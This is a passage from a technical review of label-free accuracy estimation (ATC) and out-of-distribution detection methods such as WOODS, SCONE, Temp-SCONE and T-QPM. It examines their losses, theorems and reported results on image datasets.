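If the estimate is used only to choose a model, it cannot distort training, but it still favours overconfident models. Suppose ten classifiers all have an accuracy of 80%, and their ATC estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of five points. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 87.7% on average. Choosing that model does no harm here because all ten are equally accurate, but its estimate is almost eight points too high.

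The choice of network goes wrong when some candidates have collapsed. Kim and colleagues adapted networks with Tent under many settings and compared rules for choosing among them without target labels. One rule was to pick the network with the lowest entropy on the target data. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the networks it picked were on average only 2.65 points less accurate than the best candidate, but on the tissue images they were 32.29 points less accurate. When the candidates differed only in learning rate, the gap was 48.37 points. Choosing the network with the highest accuracy on labelled source data left a gap of 1.14 points in that test. They didn't try ATC as a selection rule, but the result is a good reason to check source accuracy before comparing any confidence-based estimates.

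*REFIT* (2026) uses ATC more cautiously, to check a single model after a correction. The system recognises when someone is wearing a motion sensor in the wrong place and corrects for it without labels. It then computes the ATC estimate on the corrected data with a threshold fitted earlier on other users. If the estimate is below the accuracy the application needs, the system discards the corrected model's predictions and asks the user to put the sensor back in place. The system does not refit the threshold after the correction, so the check could still pass a model that has become confidently wrong.

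## Temp-SCONE: penalising changes in ATC over time

Temp-SCONE trains an image classifier on data that changes over time and adds a term to the training loss that penalises changes in ATC between time steps. Naiknaware and colleagues presented it at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop on unreliable data. They hypothesised that steadier confidence would improve accuracy at later time steps and reduce disruption when the data changes. The rest of the method comes from the earlier methods WOODS and SCONE, which train a classifier to reject images of classes it has never seen.

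### Familiar, shifted and unknown images

Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, give the example of a self-driving system whose training images show cars in sunshine. On the road, its camera records more cars in sunshine (familiar images), cars in snow (covariate-shifted images) and an occasional deer (an unknown class). The system should recognise both kinds of car and reject the deer. Bai and colleagues treat the unlabelled "wild" data as a mixture:

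$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1 - \pi_c - \pi_s)\,P_{\text{familiar}} + \pi_c\,P_{\text{shifted}} + \pi_s\,P_{\text{unknown}}$$

Here $\pi_c$ and $\pi_s$ are the shares of shifted and unknown-class images. Training also uses a separate labelled set of familiar images, but the wild images have no labels showing which group they belong to. In Temp-SCONE, the mixture can change from one time step to the next, and each step has new labelled familiar images.

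The results are measured by accuracy on familiar images, accuracy on shifted images, and the false positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of unknown-class images that the detector accepts when its cut-off lets through 95% of familiar ones. ATC applies only to the familiar and shifted images, since no prediction for an image of a deer can be correct if "deer" is not among the classes.

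### Energy and the WOODS constraints

WOODS and SCONE decide whether to reject an image by its energy:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

This is the Energy score from earlier with *T* = 1 and the sign reversed, so large logits give low energy. An image with logits of 3, 1 and 0 has an energy of −3.17, while one with logits of −2, −3 and −3 has an energy of +1.45. The detector's boundary is at zero, so it accepts the first image and rejects the second.

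Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, introduced WOODS, which trains the classifier and the detector together. It minimises the share of wild images that the detector accepts, subject to two limits:

- the detector may reject at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the labelled familiar images
- the classification loss on those images must stay below a limit $\tau$

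These limits make it possible to learn from wild data without a clean set of unknown-class examples. Suppose 10% of the wild images belong to unknown classes, the rest are familiar, and $\alpha$ is 5%. A detector that accepts 95% of the familiar images and all the unknown ones accepts 95.5% of the wild data. It cannot reject many more familiar images without breaking the first limit, but rejecting all the unknown ones would reduce the accepted share to 85.5%.

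As with ATC, these counts have no useful gradient, so WOODS replaces them with sigmoids. It enforces each limit with the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds $\lambda u + \frac{\beta}{2}u^2$ to the training loss when a loss exceeds its limit by *u*. The multiplier $\lambda$ grows while the violation continues, and $\beta$ grows after any epoch (one pass through the training data) that ends with a violation above a set tolerance.

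### The margin in SCONE

WOODS assumes that wild images are either familiar or of an unknown class. If the wild data also contains shifted images, the detector can lower its acceptance rate by rejecting them too, since the limits apply only to the labelled familiar images. Training then pushes down all the logits of a shifted image, such as a car in snow, which makes its class probabilities nearly uniform and causes mistakes.

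Bai and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, with wild data that was 50% noisy CIFAR-10 images and 10% house numbers. WOODS classified 52.76% of noisy test images correctly, compared with 75.05% for ordinary training. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) found the same conflict in other leading detection methods, whose accuracy could drop sharply under even minor noise.

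SCONE requires the labelled familiar images to have energy below a negative margin $\eta$, while the boundary for wild images stays at zero. The margin increases the logits of familiar images and also those of shifted images, because the network gives similar outputs for similar images. With $\eta = 0$, SCONE is identical to WOODS. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Margin $\eta$ | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, shifted | False positive rate |
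|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.86 | 52.76 | 2.11 |
| −2 | 95.00 | 58.47 | 3.19 |
| −10 | 94.65 | 84.69 | 10.86 |
| −20 | 94.81 | 84.57 | 19.04 |
| −50 | 94.83 | 84.56 | 19.24 |

A margin of −10 raises accuracy on noisy images by 32 points but also makes the model accept five times as many house numbers. Larger margins only make detection worse. The same trade-off appeared on 100 ImageNet classes, where accuracy on noisy images rose from 44.46% to 65.34% and the false positive rate rose from 10.50% to 27.13%.

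Bai and colleagues prove a result for two classes that explains the gain in accuracy. Let the logits be $h/2$ and $-h/2$, so that the sign of *h* determines the predicted class. Suppose that every shifted image lies within a distance *d* of a familiar image of the same class, measured in the network's features, and that *h* changes by at most *L* per unit of distance. If every familiar image is on the correct side with energy below $\eta$, then the network classifies every shifted image correctly whenever

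$$\eta < -\log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2} L d$$

The energy is always at least $-\log 2 - |h|/2$, so if every familiar image has an energy below this margin, $|h|$ is greater than *Ld* for all of them. A step of length *d* changes *h* by at most *Ld*, so it cannot reverse the sign of *h*. With *L* = 2 and *d* = 1, any margin below −1.69 is low enough.

The result also guarantees that the detector accepts every shifted image. But with these logits the energy never exceeds $-\log 2$, so the detector would accept unknown-class images too. The proof therefore supports only SCONE's accuracy on shifted images, and the evidence that it can still reject unknown ones is experimental.

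### The loss that Temp-SCONE adds

SCONE trains on one fixed mixture. Naiknaware and colleagues found that its performance dropped considerably when the data changed to a new domain. At each time step after the first, Temp-SCONE calculates a penalty as follows:

1. Compute smoothed ATC on the familiar images, $a_t$, and separately on the shifted images, $b_t$.
2. Look up the stored values from the previous time step, $a_{t-1}$ and $b_{t-1}$.
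3. Add any fall in the familiar value to any rise in the shifted value.
4. Multiply the total by an adaptive weight, which is larger when the drift is larger.

In symbols, with $[u]_+$ equal to *u* when it is positive and zero otherwise,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{temp}} = w_t \big( [a_{t-1} - a_t]_+ + [b_t - b_{t-1}]_+ \big)$$

A second variant uses average confidence in place of smoothed ATC. The algorithm's comments describe the two parts as a decrease in confidence on familiar images and an increase on shifted ones. The second part may be meant to limit overconfidence, but the paper doesn't explain the choice.

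The first step is harder to apply outside an experiment because it requires knowing which images are shifted, and the wild mixture contains both shifted and unknown-class images without labels. Naiknaware and colleagues knew which images were shifted because they made them by adding noise or blur to familiar ones. A deployed system could do the same, but the penalty would then respond to artificial noise or blur rather than to the snow or new cameras it was meant to handle.

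For an invented example, take four images of each kind, a threshold of 0.70 and a smoothing width of 0.05, and count scores above the threshold:

| Images | Scores now | Smoothed ATC now | Stored value | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.95, 0.80, 0.72, 0.60 | 64.8% | 70% | fall of 5.2 points |
| Shifted | 0.85, 0.74, 0.66, 0.55 | 50.0% | 45% | rise of 5.0 points |

The total drift is 0.102. With an adaptive weight of 2, the temporal loss is 0.204. Training can reduce this loss by raising the familiar scores or lowering the shifted ones. It acts mostly on scores near the threshold, as the gradient of smoothed ATC implies. Training would lower the score of the shifted image at 0.74 even if the prediction for that image were correct.

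The total loss in the training algorithm is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_{\text{out}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} + \Big(\lambda u + \frac{\lambda_{\text{in}}}{2}u^2\Big) + \lambda_{\text{temp}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{temp}}$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on labelled familiar images, and the second is the loss for accepting wild images. The bracketed part enforces the limit on rejecting familiar images, and *u* is the excess over that limit. If the classification loss is 0.40, the wild loss is 0.30, *u* is 0.03, $\lambda_{\text{temp}}$ is 0.5 and the other weights are 1, the total is 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.030 + 0.102, or 0.832.

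The Temp-SCONE paper gives no formula for the adaptive weight, no values for the threshold, smoothing width or loss weights, and no link to code, though WOODS and SCONE both have public code. Its algorithm puts the margin in the wild-data term, while SCONE and the paper's own objective put it in the constraint on familiar images. This may not matter much, because the gap between the two energy targets can still be $|\eta|$. The algorithm also updates a multiplier for the limit on classification loss but never uses it in the total loss.

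A bigger uncertainty is that the algorithm does not specify when new values replace the stored ones. It calculates the temporal loss once per epoch, and a time step consists of several epochs. If it replaces the stored values every epoch, all but the first epoch of each time step compare the network with its state one epoch earlier, and the penalty hardly measures change between time steps.

### What the penalty means for estimated accuracy

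As noted earlier, Temp-SCONE's formula for ATC counts scores below the threshold, but its algorithm treats the result as confidence. The penalty has opposite effects under the two readings:

| What ATC counts | Penalised change on familiar images | Penalised change on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Scores above the threshold | fall in estimated accuracy | rise in estimated accuracy |
| Scores below the threshold | rise in estimated accuracy | fall in estimated accuracy |

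In the invented example, counting scores below the threshold gives 35.2% for familiar images, up from a stored value of 30%, and 50% for shifted images, down from 55%. The penalty therefore drops from 0.204 to zero, although the network and the images are the same.

Naiknaware and colleagues probably intended to count examples above the threshold, since this matches the algorithm's comments and the average-confidence variant. But the penalty then discourages a rise in estimated accuracy on shifted images, where the method is supposed to improve. Under either reading, the penalty discourages an apparent improvement on one of the two groups.

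Another problem is that Temp-SCONE's algorithm sets the threshold equal to the "maximum drift", a parameter that also controls the adaptive weight. Li and colleagues instead choose the threshold so that the count matches validation accuracy. Temp-SCONE's count need not match accuracy even on familiar data, so a ten-point change in the count does not mean a ten-point change in estimated accuracy.

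One number is unlikely to suit both purposes. A reasonable limit on drift might be 0.05. With ten classes, the largest probability is always at least 0.10, so every prediction would be above a threshold of 0.05 and the plain count would always be 100%. The smoothed count would also barely respond to most changes in confidence. Negative entropy is never positive, so every prediction would be below any positive threshold. Setting the parameter to 0.70 would give a more useful threshold for the largest probability, but a change of 70 percentage points between time steps is too large to be a meaningful limit on drift.

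The ten-example case shows how much the drift depends on the threshold. At ATC's threshold of 0.70, the share of examples above the threshold falls from 80% on the source to 60% on the target. At 0.60, it falls from 90% to 60%. At 0.05, it is 100% on both, so the drift would be zero.

Temp-SCONE has labels for familiar images at every time step, so it would have been easy to hold some of these images back, measure the classifier's accuracy on them and refit the threshold properly. The same labels would also give the accuracy on familiar images directly, so ATC could add new information about accuracy only on the shifted images.

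The penalty also differs from the constraint it is meant to enforce. The constraint pools familiar and shifted images and limits any change in their ATC, up or down, to a small tolerance $\epsilon$. The penalty treats the two groups separately and applies to changes in only one direction for each. The table assumes equal numbers of familiar and shifted images and counts scores above the threshold. All figures are in percentage points.

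| Change on familiar images | Change on shifted images | Change in the pooled value | Drift in the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | +10 | 0 | 20 |
| −10 | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| +20 | 0 | +10 | 0 |
| +10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the constraint holds but the penalty is large. In the third row, the pooled value changes by ten points with no penalty. In the last row, the gap between the two groups widens by 20 points without triggering the constraint or the penalty.

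The paper defines "temporal shift" with the same inequality, which has the wrong direction for this purpose. A change in ATC of at most $\epsilon$ describes stable data rather than shifted data.

Because the penalty compares each time step only with the one before, small declines can also add up. If the familiar value falls by two points at each of nine transitions, it falls 18 points in total, but each penalty is based on a drift of only two points. The count can even stay constant while accuracy falls, as in the earlier example of a steady estimate.

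### Results on gradually changing data

Naiknaware and colleagues tested Temp-SCONE on two image datasets that change over time. CLEAR contains photographs from ten successive periods, and Yearbook contains portraits of US high school students taken over a century, divided into seven periods with 11 classes each. They made shifted versions of the images with Gaussian noise or blur, and took unknown-class images from other datasets, such as scenes for CLEAR and other faces for Yearbook. They trained a convolutional network (a WideResNet) and a small vision transformer on the periods in order.

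The Temp-SCONE paper concludes that its method beat SCONE at every time step, but its detailed results are less uniform. On CLEAR, the convolutional network with Temp-SCONE was slightly less accurate than with SCONE on familiar images in the early periods. Its accuracy gains on noisy images were larger and lasted longer, and its results for unknown classes were mixed. The transformer did better with Temp-SCONE on both familiar and noisy images, and the ATC variant had the lowest false positive rate in the later periods.

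On Yearbook, SCONE's results for the transformer fluctuated, with early drops in accuracy and high false positive rates. Both Temp-SCONE variants had smoother results and were more accurate in the early and middle periods. The ATC variant recovered more accuracy after the initial decline, and the average confidence variant detected unknown classes more steadily. Naiknaware and colleagues report that at least one variant was more accurate than SCONE on corrupted images with either network. Taking the better of two variants after seeing the results favours Temp-SCONE, because it has two chances to beat SCONE by random variation.

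These experiments are the main evidence for the method, but the paper shows them only as plots, without exact figures for the gains. It reports no repeated runs or error bars, whereas Bai and colleagues ran SCONE three times and gave standard errors. Comparing Temp-SCONE with SCONE, which lacks the temporal loss, tests that loss as a whole. No experiment tests the penalties on familiar and shifted images separately, or replaces the adaptive weight with a constant.

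Penalising changes in average confidence, which requires no threshold, produced many of the same improvements as penalising changes in ATC. Any benefit may therefore come mostly from restraining changes in confidence generally, and little from ATC's link to accuracy.

### Results on unrelated datasets

Naiknaware and colleagues also trained on four unrelated datasets in turn, to see what happens when the data don't change gradually. The unknown-class images came from a different collection at each step. The table gives percentages for the convolutional network with Gaussian noise, in the order SCONE, Temp-SCONE with ATC, and Temp-SCONE with average confidence.

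| Familiar dataset | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, shifted | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.18 / 93.41 / 93.41 | 59.25 / 59.41 / 59.80 | 4.52 / 4.24 / 4.24 |
| Imagenette | 5.10 / 5.06 / 5.06 | 7.29 / 7.33 / 7.08 | 95.96 / 96.00 / 95.72 |
| CINIC-10 | 73.66 / 73.81 / 74.84 | 47.90 / 48.05 / 48.28 | 82.76 / 83.04 / 80.12 |
| STL-10 | 46.54 / 46.47 / 47.05 | 33.37 / 33.57 / 33.07 | 88.84 / 89.01 / 87.42 |

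The three methods have nearly the same accuracy at every step. The paper includes eight such experiments with this network, covering four choices of unknown-class images and two kinds of corruption. Over the last three datasets in all eight experiments, accuracy on shifted images averages 32.0% for SCONE and 31.9% for both versions of Temp-SCONE. The average false positive rate is 72.0% for SCONE, 72.3% for Temp-SCONE with average confidence and 73.9% for Temp-SCONE with ATC.

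The temporal loss is zero at the first step, so the methods should be equivalent there, and any gap between them is a rough indication of random variation. When the unknown-class images were house numbers and the corruption was blur, the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 at that step was 65.04% for SCONE and 50.00% for Temp-SCONE with average confidence. With noise, it was 56.08% for SCONE and 64.88% for Temp-SCONE with ATC. The temporal loss cannot have caused these gaps, so differences of a few points at later steps are weak evidence for or against it.

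Naiknaware and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the temporal loss, which assumes gradual change. But the network also failed to learn some of the new datasets. Its accuracy on Imagenette was about half the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes. Most Imagenette classes, such as churches and parachutes, do not occur in CIFAR-10, whereas CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 and STL-10 shares nine. This pattern suggests that the network mostly kept the classes it had learned from CIFAR-10 and learned little from the later datasets.

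The transformer seems to have changed even less. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 83.16% in all 24 combinations of method, corruption and unknown-class images. Training on such different wild data should have changed it at least slightly. The near-identical results for SCONE and Temp-SCONE on this network may only mean that the extra training had almost no effect.

SCONE also did worse here than in the original experiments by Bai and colleagues. Its accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images was about 59%, compared with 84.69% in their experiments, which used the same type of WideResNet. The noise here may have been stronger or the margin less suitable. It is hard to know how much of Temp-SCONE's advantage on CLEAR and Yearbook would remain against a well-tuned SCONE.

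### The theorem on confidence and error

Naiknaware and colleagues support the method with a theorem about how the error on shifted images changes between two time steps. Let $\text{Err}_t$ be the average cross-entropy loss on shifted images at step *t*, and $\text{Conf}_t$ the largest predicted probability. With simplified notation, the theorem is

$$\text{Err}_{t+1} - \text{Err}_t \;\geq\; -\kappa D - \kappa R - cF + C + \text{Conf}_t - \text{Conf}_{t+1}$$

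*D* measures how much the shifted images differ from the unknown-class images, summed over both time steps. *R* grows with the detector's loss on unknown classes. *F* is the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to the network's weights. The remaining letters are constants for the pair of time steps.

The theorem has three assumptions:

- At each time step, the true class probabilities are a constant distance from uniform.
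- The network's predicted probabilities and the true ones belong to the same family of distributions, and their parameters differ by a bounded amount.
- There is a constant $Z_t$ such that the average entropy of the true labels on shifted images rises by at least $Z_t + \text{Conf}_t - \text{Conf}_{t+1}$.

The proof takes Zhang and colleagues' lower bound on the error at the later time step and subtracts an upper bound on the error at the earlier one. Entropy appears in both bounds, and the third assumption replaces the change in entropy with the change in confidence.

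Guaranteeing that the penalty protects accuracy would require an upper bound on the increase in error, but the theorem gives only a lower bound. If confidence stays constant, the last two terms cancel, and the theorem still allows the error to rise by any amount. The bound also weakens when confidence rises, which can happen without any gain in accuracy.

The third assumption links confidence to error, but it places no restriction on the constant $Z_t$, so we can choose $Z_t$ to make the assumption true for any two time steps. $Z_t$ then becomes part of *C* in the theorem. If confidence falls by an extra 0.1 while the entropy stays the same, lowering $Z_t$ by 0.1 offsets the change exactly. The confidence terms would be informative only if $Z_t$ were fixed in advance.

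The paper motivates this assumption with a lemma that lower entropy implies a larger top probability. The lemma holds if the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other classes, as the proof assumes, but not in general. The two three-class predictions compared earlier are a counterexample, because the one with lower entropy has the smaller top probability.

The theorem also covers a method that differs from Temp-SCONE in two ways. Its confidence term is the largest probability instead of the share of scores above a threshold, and its detection loss comes from detectors that use softmax probabilities instead of energy. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the penalty than the theorem is.

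### From accuracy to coverage

Two of the four researchers behind Temp-SCONE have since developed T-QPM, which appears to be the only other method with ATC in its loss. Naiknaware and Sekeh (2026), in *T-QPM*, use it to detect unknown classes in images that come with captions. The method keeps CLIP, the image-and-text model described earlier, unchanged. It scores each image by combining four comparisons:

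- the image with the names of the known classes
- the image with the typical pattern of probabilities for each class in that period
- the caption with the class names
- the caption with the typical patterns

According to the paper's formulas, training adjusts only two weights in this combination.

The paper expands ATC as "Above-Threshold Coverage". It sets the threshold at the first time step so that 1% of familiar training images score below it, and keeps it fixed after that. The penalty is the absolute change in the smoothed count since the previous step, calculated separately for clean and corrupted images. The formula again counts images below the threshold, while the text describes the fraction above it. This doesn't affect the penalty, because the two fractions add up to one and the penalty depends only on the size of the change.

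This version measures the share of familiar images that the detector accepts. It no longer estimates accuracy, because that share starts near 99% whatever the classifier's accuracy is. Keeping the share steady is a sensible goal for a detector with a fixed cut-off, and it avoids the confusion in Temp-SCONE about which changes the penalty should discourage.

Naiknaware and Sekeh also tested the contribution of each loss. With 100 CLEAR classes as familiar images and the COCO collection as unknown ones, they report these false positive rates:

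| Loss terms in training | False positive rate (%) |
|---|---|
| All four | 10.28 |
| Without the temporal penalty | 24.92 |
| Without the classification loss | 21.72 |
| Without the loss for consistency under corruption | 19.62 |
| Without the detection loss | 16.82 |

Removing the temporal penalty hurt performance the most. Performance also depended on the penalty's weight. The rate was 21.30% at a quarter of the chosen weight and 19.60% at five times the chosen weight. Taken at face value, these results support penalising drift much more directly than anything in the Temp-SCONE experiments.

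But the table doesn't match the paper's formulas, in which the total loss has only three terms and no detection loss. The main results, averaged over three runs, give a false positive rate of 17.42% for the same datasets, which is close to the 16.82% without the detection loss. The 10.28% figure may therefore come from a different version of the method.

The effect of the classification loss is also hard to explain. According to the formulas, this loss depends only on CLIP's fixed outputs and not on the two trainable weights, so removing it should change nothing, but in the table removing it doubles the false positive rate. The paper mentions training a "projection module" that the formulas leave out, which might account for the result. Because the paper doesn't clearly describe what was trained, the benefit of the temporal penalty is also uncertain.

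T-QPM did better than three other CLIP-based detectors on every combination of datasets in the main results, but the paper doesn't compare it with Temp-SCONE. T-QPM's false positive rate still rose over time, from 17.42% in an early period to 20.51% in a late one on the same datasets. For DPM, the method T-QPM extends, the rate rose from 41.53% to 46.73%.

Both methods compare each time step only with the one before it. *Theoretical Grounding of Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Reinforcement Learning Optimizer* (2026) studies how the whole sequence of updates affects a detector's later performance. It notes that research on online adaptation has focused on improving predictions at each step and has not analysed how an update affects the detection of unknown classes in future data. A network could keep a drift penalty low at every step and still end up with an energy boundary that works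 badly several periods later.
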